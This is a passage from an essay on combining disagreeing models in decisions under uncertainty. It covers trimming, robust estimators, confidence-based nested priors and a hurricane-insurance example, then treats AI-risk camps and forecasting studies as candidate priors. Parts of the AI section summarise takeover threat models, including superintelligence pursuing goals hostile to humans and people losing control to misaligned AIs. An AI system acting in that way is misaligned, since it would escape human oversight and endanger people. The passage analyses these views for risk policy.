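Trimming also did well in a simulated epidemic, but under an assumption that favoured it. In *Context-dependent representation*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues added a model with an unusually high transmission rate to four others, then compared trimmed and untrimmed pools' forecasts of the peak number of weekly cases. The trimmed pool beat the untrimmed one on 69% of simulated outcomes. In every simulation, however, the true transmission rate lay within the range of the other four models, so the outlier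 was always wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show how trimming performs when the outlier is right.

Of camps A to D, exterior trimming removes A and D. B and C average 2%, and their worst losses are 3 without the safeguard and 4.6 with it, so the government rejects the safeguard whether it uses the average or maxmin. Interior trimming removes B and C instead. A and D average about 10%, and the government adopts the safeguard. Choosing between the two kinds of trimming requires knowing whether the camps as a group are too confident or not confident enough, but nobody can check this because the catastrophes in question have never happened.

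Exterior trimming fails to remove D's influence if another camp nearly duplicates D. Suppose a second institute copies D's methods and also reports 20%. The government again drops one camp from each end, leaving B, C and one of the two at 20%. Their average is 8%, and their worst losses are 20 and 8, so the government adopts the safeguard under both rules. It should therefore look for copies before it trims.

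Anyone trimming the camps also has to choose what to rank them by. Ranking by probability of catastrophe puts camp E in the middle, at 1%, so the trim keeps E and its cost of 25, even though E is the obvious outlier on the cost of the safeguard.

### How many members it takes to break a rule

Statisticians compare rules of this kind by their breakdown point, the smallest share of members that can move the result without limit by reporting absurd figures. A claimed cost has no upper limit, unlike a probability, which can't exceed 100%. Suppose all five camps are in the set, and E raises its estimate of the safeguard's cost from 25 to 2,500.

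| Rule | Loss with the safeguard, E at 25 | Loss with the safeguard, E at 2,500 | Camps needed to move it without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.2 | 504 | 1 of 5 |
| Lowest value under the distance limit, b = 0.1 | 11.0 | 727 | 1 of 5 |
| Average after trimming one loss from each end | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2 of 5 |
| Median | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3 of 5 |
| Maxmin | 25.2 | 2,500 | 1 of 5 |

One member can still break the average or maxmin in a larger panel. A trimmed average that drops 10% of the members from each end tolerates absurd figures from up to 10% of them, and the median tolerates almost half. Maxmin is vulnerable in only one direction, so a camp that promised enormous benefits from the safeguard would distort the average but not the minimum.

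The distance limit does no better than the plain average on this measure because it caps a camp's weight but not what the camp may claim. As with Cogley and Sargent's simulated central bank, even a small weight can't keep the expected loss down if the loss a camp predicts is unlimited. Epsilon-contamination has a similar weakness when Q contains every distribution. Anyone who puts one state with a cost of 2,500 on the list of possible states adds at least 2,500ε to the expected loss with the safeguard.

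Huber's own remedy keeps every figure but limits its influence. The lecture notes *Robust estimators* define the estimate as the value that minimises a total penalty. Each figure's penalty grows with the square of its distance from the estimate up to some distance c, as for an average, and in a straight line beyond c, as for a median. Moving a distant figure further away therefore no longer shifts the estimate. With c at 3 percentage points, the combined figure for camps A to D is 2.4%, and it would stay there if D reported 90% instead of 20%. D still raises the combined figure, but by a limited amount. The government rejects the safeguard at this c and adopts it once c passes about 11 points, so the decision again depends on a number that somebody must choose.

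### When the outlier is right

All these limits assume that a figure far from the others is probably less reliable. In problems about rare disasters, it may be more reliable, because most experts can be right about ordinary conditions while one camp has noticed the mechanism that leads to catastrophe. Trimming one camp from each end also treats two unequal mistakes as equally serious. If the government trims D and D is right, going without the safeguard has an expected loss of 20 instead of 8, a difference of 12. If it keeps D and one of the other camps is right, the unnecessary safeguard adds at most 3.9 to the expected loss.

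Centring can also produce a belief that everyone knows to be false. In an example that Athanassoglou and Bosetti credit to a referee, two experts describe a container of water, one as freezing and the other as boiling, and one of them must be right. With a small b, every prior in the set implies that the water is tepid. Athanassoglou and Bosetti concede that their method would probably lead to bad decisions here, and advise either choosing b large enough to include each expert's unmixed view or using a different framework.

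A 1997 climate study by Woodward and Bishop reduces the disagreement to two experts, one who expects moderate damage from warming and one who expects a catastrophe. Woodward and Bishop argue for maxmin, which here means choosing the emissions path that is best if the catastrophic forecast is right. The possibility of learning the true damage later strengthened their conclusion. Neither forecast can be trimmed as an outlier, because with only two experts there is no middle view to compare them with.

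Even when all the members are credible, a central estimate can leave out information that matters to the decision. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023) pooled several teams' forecasts for different responses to a COVID-19 outbreak. For a county with 200 hospital beds, the median peak in hospital patients was about the same whether the county remained closed or chose a two-week intervention, but the chance of running out of beds was 11% under one option and 34% under the other.

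Without a limit, anyone who can enter the set can steer the decision. Under maxmin with camps A to D, opponents can block the safeguard by adding one institute that puts its cost above 19.8. Supporters can respond with a camp that puts the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and opponents with one that puts the cost at 60. Both sides can continue this without learning anything about the catastrophe. Trimming removes the incentive to exaggerate, since a camp beyond the cut gains nothing by moving from 20% to 40%, but it creates an incentive to send a second institute.

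Both arguments are sound, and which should prevail depends on why the figure is extreme. Howerton, Runge and colleagues note in *Context-dependent representation* that an outlying forecast may reflect scientific uncertainty or a technical error, such as an anomaly in the data, and that the difference may affect how to weight it. A trimming rule treats the two alike. This does little harm when there are many forecasts, outcomes arrive every week, and most outliers turn out to be mistakes, as with COVID-19 projections. Trimming is hard to defend when a government must make a one-time decision using four camps, one of which has passed the entry threshold and predicts a disaster.

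Contamination by named camps seems the better tool for the safeguard decision. The government can first check D's figure for errors and copies, then calculate the ε at which its decision changes. If it still goes without the safeguard, and D is the only contaminant, it has accepted odds of at least four to one against D. Anyone, including D's members, can then dispute those odds. If E has also passed the threshold, the government has to name E too, and no ε favours the safeguard. The argument should then turn to whether the safeguard would cost 25, which a trial or a detailed costing may answer.

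## Admitting more models as the stakes rise

So far the government has used the same set of priors for every decision. A camp with weak evidence is therefore either included for both a minor regulation and a safeguard against catastrophe, or excluded for both. Under the confidence approach, the government instead has a series of nested sets, each containing the last, and uses a wider one when more is at stake. Brian Hill proposed this approach in 2013, and the philosopher Richard Bradley developed it in a 2017 book, *Decision Theory with a Human Face*.

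### Two bets that differ only in size

*Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) describes a regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The meteorologists disagree somewhat, but the governor takes a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 as representative and approves the factory. The project falls through, and another developer proposes growing genetically modified maize on the site. Its pollen is as likely to reach other farms as the fumes were, but both the benefits and the possible damage are a thousand times larger. The governor is no longer confident enough in the estimate to rely on it.

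Hill restates the problem as two bets on a draw from an urn of a million balls. The governor knows for certain that no more than 10,000 balls are red, and advisers estimate that no more than ten are.

| Bet | If blue | If red | Expected value with 10 red balls | Expected value with 10,000 red balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +$10,000 | −$1 million | +$9,989.90 | −$100 |
| Large | +$10 million | −$1 billion | +$9.99 million | −$100,000 |

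It seems reasonable to take the small bet on the advisers' word and decline the large one. Plain maxmin rules this out if utility is proportional to money, because under any fixed set of priors the large bet is worth a thousand times as much as the small one, so the governor must take both or neither. The smooth ambiguity model is more flexible, but Hill proves that it can't represent an ambiguity-averse governor who also uses the 10,000 figure for every version of the bet that could lose more than $10 million.

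### Confidence levels, stakes and cautiousness

In the confidence approach, a decision maker holds a claim about probability at a given confidence level if the claim is true of every prior in the set for that level. Wider sets support fewer claims but with more confidence. Suppose data on a reactor component give a 95% confidence interval of 0.02–0.05% for its chance of failure, and a 99% interval of 0.005–0.065%. An engineer who relies on these data should be more confident that the chance is below 0.065% than that it is above 0.02%.

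The stakes measure how much depends on the decision. A cautiousness function, D, assigns a set of priors to each level of stakes and never assigns a narrower set to higher stakes. Combined with maxmin, this gives

V(a) = min over p in D(σ(a)) of [ Σₛ p(s) · u(a(s)) ]

where σ(a) is the stakes of option a, and the other symbols are those of the maxmin formula. If D always selects the same set, the rule is plain maxmin.

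Unlike a single set of priors, nested sets keep beliefs separate from the attitude to uncertainty. Hill proves that if two people have the same utilities and the same nested sets, one is more averse to ambiguity exactly when that person's D selects a set at least as wide as the other's at every level of stakes. Scientists can therefore supply the nested sets while the government supplies D. The scientists only have to order the sets, whereas the smooth model would require them to give each prior a numerical weight.

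The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already attaches confidence levels to probability statements in its reports. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) uses the panel's findings on climate sensitivity as an example. The panel has high confidence that the probability of a value between 2.5°C and 4°C is at least 66%, and medium confidence that the probability of a value below 5°C is at least 90%. A policymaker who needs only medium confidence can use both statements, so no prior in the set gives values above 5°C more than a 10% probability. One who needs high confidence can use only the first statement, and has to consider priors that give values above 5°C a probability of up to about a third.

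*Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, by Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, turns the approach into a procedure:

1. Arrange the candidate claims about the probability in nested sets, from the most precise to the least.
2. Group the sets into a few confidence levels, such as low, medium and high, by a standard of evidence that stays the same across decisions.
3. Rate the stakes from 0 to 1.
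4. Use the cautiousness function to find the level that those stakes require.
5. Take the narrowest set at that level and apply maxmin or another rule to it.

The decision maker uses the narrowest set because the second step treats all sets within a level as equally well supported, and the narrowest excludes the most possibilities.

### Pricing a hurricane contract

The procedure came out of work with an insurance company whose scientists approached the three philosophers in 2016. Their worked example, with invented figures, is an insurer that sells one contract, which pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021. The insurer has to hold $100,000 in capital, which costs 5% a year, so

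minimum premium = $5,000 + $100,000 × probability of a strike

Ten models supply the probability. Their weights come from a score for predictive skill.

| Model | Probability of a strike | Weight | Range after adding this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0070 | 23.7% | 0.0070 |
| 2 | 0.0071 | 20.7% | 0.0070–0.0071 |
| 3 | 0.0068 | 15.8% | 0.0068–0.0071 |
| 4 | 0.0074 | 11.6% | 0.0068–0.0074 |
| 5 | 0.0076 | 11.5% | 0.0068–0.0076 |
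| 6 | 0.0061 | 7.3% | 0.0061–0.0076 |
| 7 | 0.0083 | 3.2% | 0.0061–0.0083 |
| 8 | 0.0086 | 3.0% | 0.0061–0.0086 |
| 9 | 0.0091 | 1.7% | 0.0061–0.0091 |
| 10 | 0.0092 | 1.6% | 0.0061–0.0092 |

The insurer first groups the ranges by how many models they include: up to four for low confidence, five to seven for medium, and eight to ten for high. The narrowest high-confidence range would then end at 0.0086, the forecast of model 8. But the modellers built model 8 for a different region and doubt its results for Florida. The insurer doesn't want a decision to depend on model 8, so it moves the eight-model range down to medium. The narrowest high-confidence range now ends at 0.0091, the forecast of model 9.

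Doubt about one model therefore widens the high-confidence set, and the minimum premium at that confidence level rises from $5,860 to $5,910. Model 8's forecast is still inside the range but no longer determines the minimum premium.

The contract is the insurer's entire business, so the risk of ruin is high, but no lives depend on it. The insurer rates the stakes at 0.75. Its cautiousness function requires low confidence for stakes below 0.6, medium from 0.6 to 0.9, and high above that. The insurer therefore needs medium confidence and uses the five-model range. Under maxmin, it chooses the top of that range, where the expected payout is largest.

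| Method | Probability used | Minimum premium |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence (best model alone) | 0.0070 | $5,700 |
| Weighted average | 0.0072 | $5,720 |
| Medium confidence | 0.0076 | $5,760 |
| High confidence | 0.0091 | $5,910 |
| Full range of ten models | 0.0092 | $5,920 |
| Weighted average, doubled | 0.0144 | $6,440 |

The last row represents the ad hoc safety margins that some insurers add. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg stress that the medium-confidence price is 10.5% lower. That comparison somewhat overstates their method's advantage, because the doubled probability is far above anything the ten models forecast, and plain maxmin over all ten would also be much cheaper. The medium-confidence price is $160, or 2.7%, below the plain maxmin price. The percentage is small because most of each premium is the cost of capital. If the insurer sold 20 such contracts and spread that cost over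 them, the medium-confidence price would be $1,010, compared with $970 for the average and $1,170 for plain maxmin. The saving over plain maxmin would then be about 14%.

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg argue that hurricane scores are too unreliable for an insurer to use only the weighted average, even if it has predicted better than any single model. They accept that the nested sets may be centred on the average. Using wider sets at higher stakes then gives some protection if the scores led to the wrong centre.

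### How to build the nested sets

The insurer trusted its scores enough to start from model 1 and add the others in order. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg offer a decision tree for cases where the scores are less reliable.

| Is there a best model? | What else is available? | How to build the sets |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | A reliable ranking of the others | Add models in order of rank |
| Yes | No reliable ranking | Add models in order of distance from the best one |
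| No | A defensible statistical method | Build ranges around the average |
| No | Nothing | Use only the full range |

If several scoring rules each rank a different model first, the centre can be a range that covers all of those models, and the next step can add every model that any rule ranks second. This is cautious but leaves few distinct sets to choose between. If the rules differ only in the lower ranks, adding the nearer of two tied models first gives finer steps.

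Distance is a poor substitute for a ranking, because a model can be close to the best one and still be bad. Yet the authors think that real hurricane models probably belong in the second row, given the doubts about scoring. In their example, distance and ranking happen to put the models in the same order.

A simple statistical method treats all the models as equally good, calculates the mean and variance of their forecasts, and takes the central 50%, 80% and so on of a normal distribution with that mean and variance. For the ten hurricane models, the mean is 0.0077 and the central 50% runs from about 0.0071 to 0.0084. An insurer that used this range as its medium level would charge about $5,840 instead of $5,760. This difference is twice the gap between the medium-confidence price and the weighted average, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the decision to use nested sets.

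In the last row, nothing supports a set narrower than the full range, and even the full range may deserve only low confidence. Stainforth and colleagues took this view of climate models. A decision maker who needs high confidence must then include probabilities outside the models' range, in the extreme case all probabilities from 0 to 1. For the hurricane contract, including them all would mean a premium of $105,000 for $100,000 of cover.

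### Grading members continuously

With nested sets, a camp still joins at one level or another. Some rules instead attach a number to each prior.

Alain Chateauneuf and José Heleno Faro proposed one such rule in 2009. Their confidence function, φ, gives each prior a value between 0 and 1. In the form that Hill gives in a survey, an option is worth

V(a) = min over p of [ (expected utility of a under p) / φ(p) ]

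Dividing by a small φ raises the expected utility under a doubtful prior, so that prior is less likely to give the minimum. This works only if no utility is negative, because dividing a negative number by a fraction lowers it, which would make a doubtful prior more likely to give the minimum.

For the safeguard decision with camps A to D, let utility be 100 minus the loss. If φ is 1 for A, B and C, the government adopts the safeguard when D's φ is above about 0.84. If utility is instead 200 minus the loss, the cutoff is 0.92. A value of φ therefore means little without a fixed zero for the utility scale. Hill adds that φ, like a single set of priors, mixes beliefs with the attitude to uncertainty.

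Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, also object to the sharp boundary of an ordinary set. If an agent takes probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 seriously, they ask, why should it be certain that no other value is right? They give each prior p a weight αₚ between 0 and 1, with at least one prior at 1, and apply the weights to regret, the shortfall from the best available option:

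weighted regret of a = max over p of [ αₚ × Σₛ p(s) · regret(a, s) ]

The decision maker chooses the option with the smallest value. In their example, a robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs and breaks either one or ten of them, depending on the height of the stairs. The customer will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for a new batch, or pay to check the box. At first both hypotheses have a weight of 1. Then a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight of the ten-broken hypothesis falls to 0.35/0.9, or about 0.39.

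| Option | Regret if one is broken | Regret if ten are broken | Largest weighted regret at first | Largest weighted regret after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,855 |
| Go back | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Check | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

The report changes the robot's choice from checking to continuing. Under the usual method for unweighted sets, which updates each prior separately, the robot would learn nothing about which hypothesis is right, even from a report that 990 cupcakes were intact.

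Going without the safeguard has a regret of 76 if the catastrophe happens, and adopting it has a regret of 4 if there is no catastrophe. With camps A to C at a weight of 1, the government adopts the safeguard if D's weight is above about 0.26. If the camps' figures are annual, each year without a catastrophe cuts D's weight by about a fifth relative to A's, and the government stops favouring the safeguard after seven such years. Epstein and Schneider's likelihood-ratio test, with a 5% cutoff, kept D in the set for 13 years. Halpern and Leung regard that cutoff as somewhat arbitrary, and their own method doesn't need one. But like the test, their method is suitable only if the process behind the observations stays the same.

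Regret also makes the choice depend on the list of options. If the robot gains a fourth option with twice the gains and losses of continuing, the largest regret from checking rises to 14,999 at the original weights, while the largest regret from continuing stays at 10,000. The robot now prefers continuing to checking, though it doesn't choose the new option. Someone could likewise change a government's decision by adding a proposal to the agenda, without adding a camp to the set.

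### Who joins first, and where the sets end

The government still has to judge the camps when the sets are nested. If it includes A, B and C at low confidence and all five camps at high confidence, it has to decide whether D or E joins at the medium level.

| Confidence required | Decision if D joins first | Decision if E joins first |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reject the safeguard | Reject |
| Medium | Adopt | Reject |
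| High | Reject | Reject |

If D joins first, raising the stakes reverses the decision twice, but if E joins first, the government never adopts the safeguard. The order depends on whether D's account of the catastrophe is better supported by evidence than E's cost estimate. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg say that how to construct the sets is the major research question for the approach. They point out that the approach uses only the ranking from a scoring rule, whereas an average also needs the sizes of the scores.

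Hill has since proposed building a group's nested sets from the experts' confidence in their own judgements, on the principle that people are less willing to compromise on beliefs they hold more confidently. In one version, each expert's objection to a probability grows with the square of its distance from the expert's own figure, multiplied by that expert's confidence. The group's sets then widen from the probability with the lowest average objection. If camp C, at 3%, is twice as confident as camp D, at 20%, the sets widen from 8.7%. An expert's confidence can also vary by subject, which a single weight per expert can't express. Hill assumes that experts are honest and well-intentioned, since otherwise a camp could gain influence just by claiming to be sure.

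The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always qualifies for the highest confidence level but is rarely useful, so someone has to decide how much narrower a high-confidence set can be. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg advise keeping one standard of evidence for all decisions. If even the widest set that the models support has poor evidence behind it, the decision maker should label it medium or low confidence, which at least makes the weakness visible. The climate panel has instead allowed for missing processes by taking the range that covers 90% of model results and calling it only "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg would rather it reported different probabilities for the range at different confidence levels.

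At high stakes, the worst member again largely determines the result. An insurer that needed high confidence would charge $5,910, only $10 less than under plain maxmin over all ten models. Most decisions about catastrophes have the highest stakes, so the approach helps least where the dispute about membership matters most. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg reply that a decision maker who finds this too cautious can choose a cautiousness function that requires only moderate confidence over a wide range of stakes, or replace maxmin with a milder rule. Athanassoglou and Bosetti used one such rule, which takes a weighted average of an option's worst and best expected utilities. With camps A to D, the government would still adopt the safeguard under this rule unless the worst case had less than about a quarter of the weight. With all five camps, it would reject the safeguard at any weight, because going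 without it has a better worst case and a better best case.

The choice can also depend on how stakes are defined. Hill uses the worst outcome of each option, but only for concreteness, and lists several alternatives. Going without the safeguard could lose 100, while adopting it could lose at most 45, even if E is right about the cost. Suppose the government requires high confidence when the possible loss is above 50 and low confidence otherwise. It then uses all five camps to evaluate going without the safeguard, which gives a worst expected loss of 20, but only A, B and C to evaluate adopting it, which gives 4.6. It therefore adopts the safeguard without considering E's objection. If the stakes are instead the worst outcome among all the options, the government uses all five camps for both options and rejects the safeguard. The second definition seems fairer here because it also counts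 the evidence against the safer option.

Stakes also depend on what else the decision maker has agreed to. A thousand copies of the governor's small bet on the same ball equal the large one. A governor who judged each copy separately would accept them all and end up with the bet that seemed too dangerous. The insurer in the example avoids this mistake by rating its contract as a share of its whole business. A government would also have to add up related risks before rating any one of them.

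Hill has also explored versions in which the decision maker need not choose. In *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016), a person has no settled preference between two options when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is lower than the stakes require. In *Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (Hill 2018), Hill treats this as a reason to leave the decision to someone else or to one's future self. For the safeguard, the government could wait for a proper costing that tests E's figure of 25. If the camps' figures are annual and D is right, each year of waiting adds 12 to the expected loss.

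## The camps on AI risk as candidate members

People who work on AI disagree about its dangers even more than camps A to D do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which reports a survey of AI experts, cites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Both are well-known researchers, so a government can't decide whom to include by credentials alone. Most of the views also aren't yet in a form that a decision rule can use.

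### Four accounts of the danger

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) rejects the common picture of two opposing sides. At least four accounts have prominent defenders.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, expect catastrophe by default. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose what those systems will end up wanting. They think a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would therefore pursue goals that leave no room for humans, and nobody would get a second try. They want an international ban on building one. In an August 2026 debate with the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, Yudkowsky said that making a superintelligence safe is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions" (gustaf,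 *Transcript*, 2026). Irving signalled strong disagreement, but in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) he gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Despite their sharp disagreement about the technical problem, both are far above the 5% at which the safeguard becomes worthwhile.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to progress very fast, but thinks people could survive if they slowed it down. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI systems taking over AI research and soon producing superintelligence. In one ending humanity loses control, and in the other it slows down in time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sets out the group's current position. The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it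 would probably require an international deal. It wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations. If those fail, it wants development to resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing to China.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see AI as a normal technology. In a 2025 essay they compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because organisations had to learn to use them. They expect people to keep control through familiar means such as auditing and monitoring, and they want policy to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. Lambert (2026) takes a related view in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He thinks models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years, but that this won't make them dramatically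 different in nature.

Others put present harms first. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause, and Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues responded by pointing to exploited workers, the mass taking of data, synthetic media and the concentration of power. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects such harms to existential risk, arguing that they may accumulate and weaken institutions until society collapses under a shock it could otherwise have survived.

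*Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what leading proponents and critics of AI said on a popular podcast, and concluded that the two sides differ mainly about causes and forecasts rather than morals. This kind of disagreement suits a set of priors, which represents differences in probabilities and assumes that everyone values the outcomes alike.

### How the positions moved in late 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was "moderately bearish in the short term" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason was that AI had gone from failing at school mathematics competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He argues that AI research resembles the kind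 of mathematics AI is best at, because researchers can measure whether a change to a model works.

On 27 November Patel hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagreed mainly about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research so quickly that years of progress take months. Kokotajlo puts the probability of this in the next three years above 50%, while Erdil puts it at 10–20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier discussion, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he thought AI was at least 30 to 35 years from driving substantial economic growth. Full automation and substantial economic growth are different events, but Erdil's timelines seem to have shortened.

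Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected this, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs in a couple of years *unless* the AI companies slow down substantially. The introduction had replaced loss of control with extinction and left out the condition about slowing down.

### What a worldview needs before it can serve as a prior

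A prior for an AI policy must give the probability of a defined event, by a stated date, under each policy the government might choose. Public statements usually lack at least one of these. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gave two figures in November 2026. One appears in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) and the other in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, defines its event more carefully than most.

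| Statement | Event | Date | Policy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None | None | About 50% |
| Christiano, in Mowshowitz | Things end disastrously | None | Press ahead as fast as possible | 50% |
| Christiano, in Patel | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Within a year | No slowdown | 1 in 3 |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | Over 10% |

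Christiano's 50% figure assumes AI development at full speed, while Irving's may average over everything governments could do, so the matching numbers may not reflect agreement. If Irving expected a slowdown that halved the risk, Irving's figure for full-speed development would be higher than 50%. The one-in-three figure concerns a capability, and turning it into a probability of catastrophe also requires the chance that people fail to control such a system.

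The decision can depend on a missing number, the probability q that a rapid feedback loop would lead to catastrophe. If we ignore every other route, Kokotajlo's probability of catastrophe is at least 0.5q, which exceeds 5% once q is above 10%. Erdil's is between 0.1q and 0.2q, so it exceeds 5% only if q is above 25–50%. If q is 60%, both would adopt the safeguard despite disagreeing about timing, but if q is 20%, only Kokotajlo would. The two also discussed how well future AIs would treat people, which matters as much to this decision as the date.

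### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute has done the most careful work on turning these worldviews into numbers. In a 2022 tournament, it found that AI experts thought extinction from AI was much more likely than did "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up study in April and May 2023 of why the two groups disagreed.

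The study recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers. Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants debated online and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

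| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the start | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

Even this small convergence was partly due to events outside the study. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release. Their original forecasts had therefore included a guess about policy. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

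The sceptics thought that many unlikely things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group replied that survival also requires many things to go right, and pointed to the many species that died out after humans arrived. Both groups expected AI to surpass humans at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

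### The two groups in the safeguard example

At the end of the study, the concerned group's median was 20%, the same as camp D's, and the sceptics' median was 0.12%, close to camp A's. With only the sceptics in the set, the government rejects the safeguard. Adding the concerned group reverses the decision under maxmin, as adding camp D did. Adding the sceptics to a set that already contains the concerned group does not change the decision.

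The sceptics do matter if the government averages the groups' probabilities. With equal weights, the average is 10.1% and the government would still adopt the safeguard, but it would reject it if the concerned group had less than about 24.5% of the weight. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights gives only 1.7%, so the government would reject the safeguard.

The definition of the event matters at least as much. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years and about a wider group of bad outcomes that included halving the population and a severe fall in well-being.

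| Event before 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Sceptics' loss without / with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% | 0.12 / 4.02 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years | 32% | 1% | 1 / 4.2 |
| Any of the wider group of bad outcomes | 35% | 7.6% | 7.6 / 5.5 |

In the last row, even the median sceptic favours the safeguard. The table counts each event as a loss of 100, which overstates some of the wider outcomes. At 7.6%, the safeguard is worth its cost if those outcomes average a loss of at least 66 and it reduces them all by the same four-fifths. A ministry that asked only about extinction would not learn that the sceptics might favour the safeguard.

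The groups almost agree on the risk over the next thousand years, which the concerned put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. However, a government shouldn't use those figures to justify a safeguard today, because much of the risk that sceptics expect comes after 2100, when governments can act with more knowledge.

### Probabilities under each policy

Participants also forecast how likely the catastrophe would be if particular events happened by 2030. The last column of the table below gives the highest cost at which a maxmin government with both groups in its set would adopt each policy, if a catastrophe costs 100. This calculation treats the forecasts as if they measured each policy's effect.

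| Policy in place by 2030 | Concerned, with / without the policy | Sceptics, with / without the policy | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 9% / 21.75% | 0.09% / 0.10% | 12.75 |
| A package of AI regulation | 18% / 27.77% | 0.10% / 0.14% | 9.8 |
| US–Chinese membership of a safety organisation | 17% / 22.22% | 0.10% / 0.12% | 5.2 |
| US testing requirement before deployment | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0 |

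To choose a policy, a government needs to know what the probability would be if it imposed this pause tomorrow, with everything else as it is today. The forecasts don't quite measure that, because most participants considered what the policy's existence would reveal about the world. Governments might agree to a pause only after something alarming had happened, which would make the pause look less useful than it is. Or a pause might be a sign of a world that cooperates well, which would make it look more useful than it is. The researchers also calculated the "without" figures from participants' other answers.

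A "pause" also needs a precise definition. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) complains that the writer Scott Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving defends a pause in which one company moves staff to safety and product work, and which ends if other companies don't follow. If camps are defined by their account of the danger, Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Lifland belong to the same one, but Lifland's call to pause as soon as possible fits poorly with Alexander's criticism. Two people can assign the same probability to catastrophe and still need separate priors if the calculation includes policy.

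### Camps that expect a safeguard to fail or do harm

Camp E, which expected the safeguard itself to cost 25, has real counterparts. When Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training frontier AI, the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, *DealBook AGI panel*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor warn that strict limits on who may build AI would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Lifland quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that by September the industry was split over a coordinated slowdown.

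wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, gives the argument closest to camp E's. The pseudonymous essay, posted to a forum, holds that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" that is hard to end. Never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the opposite. The harm from over-regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people won't forget a technology that valuable.

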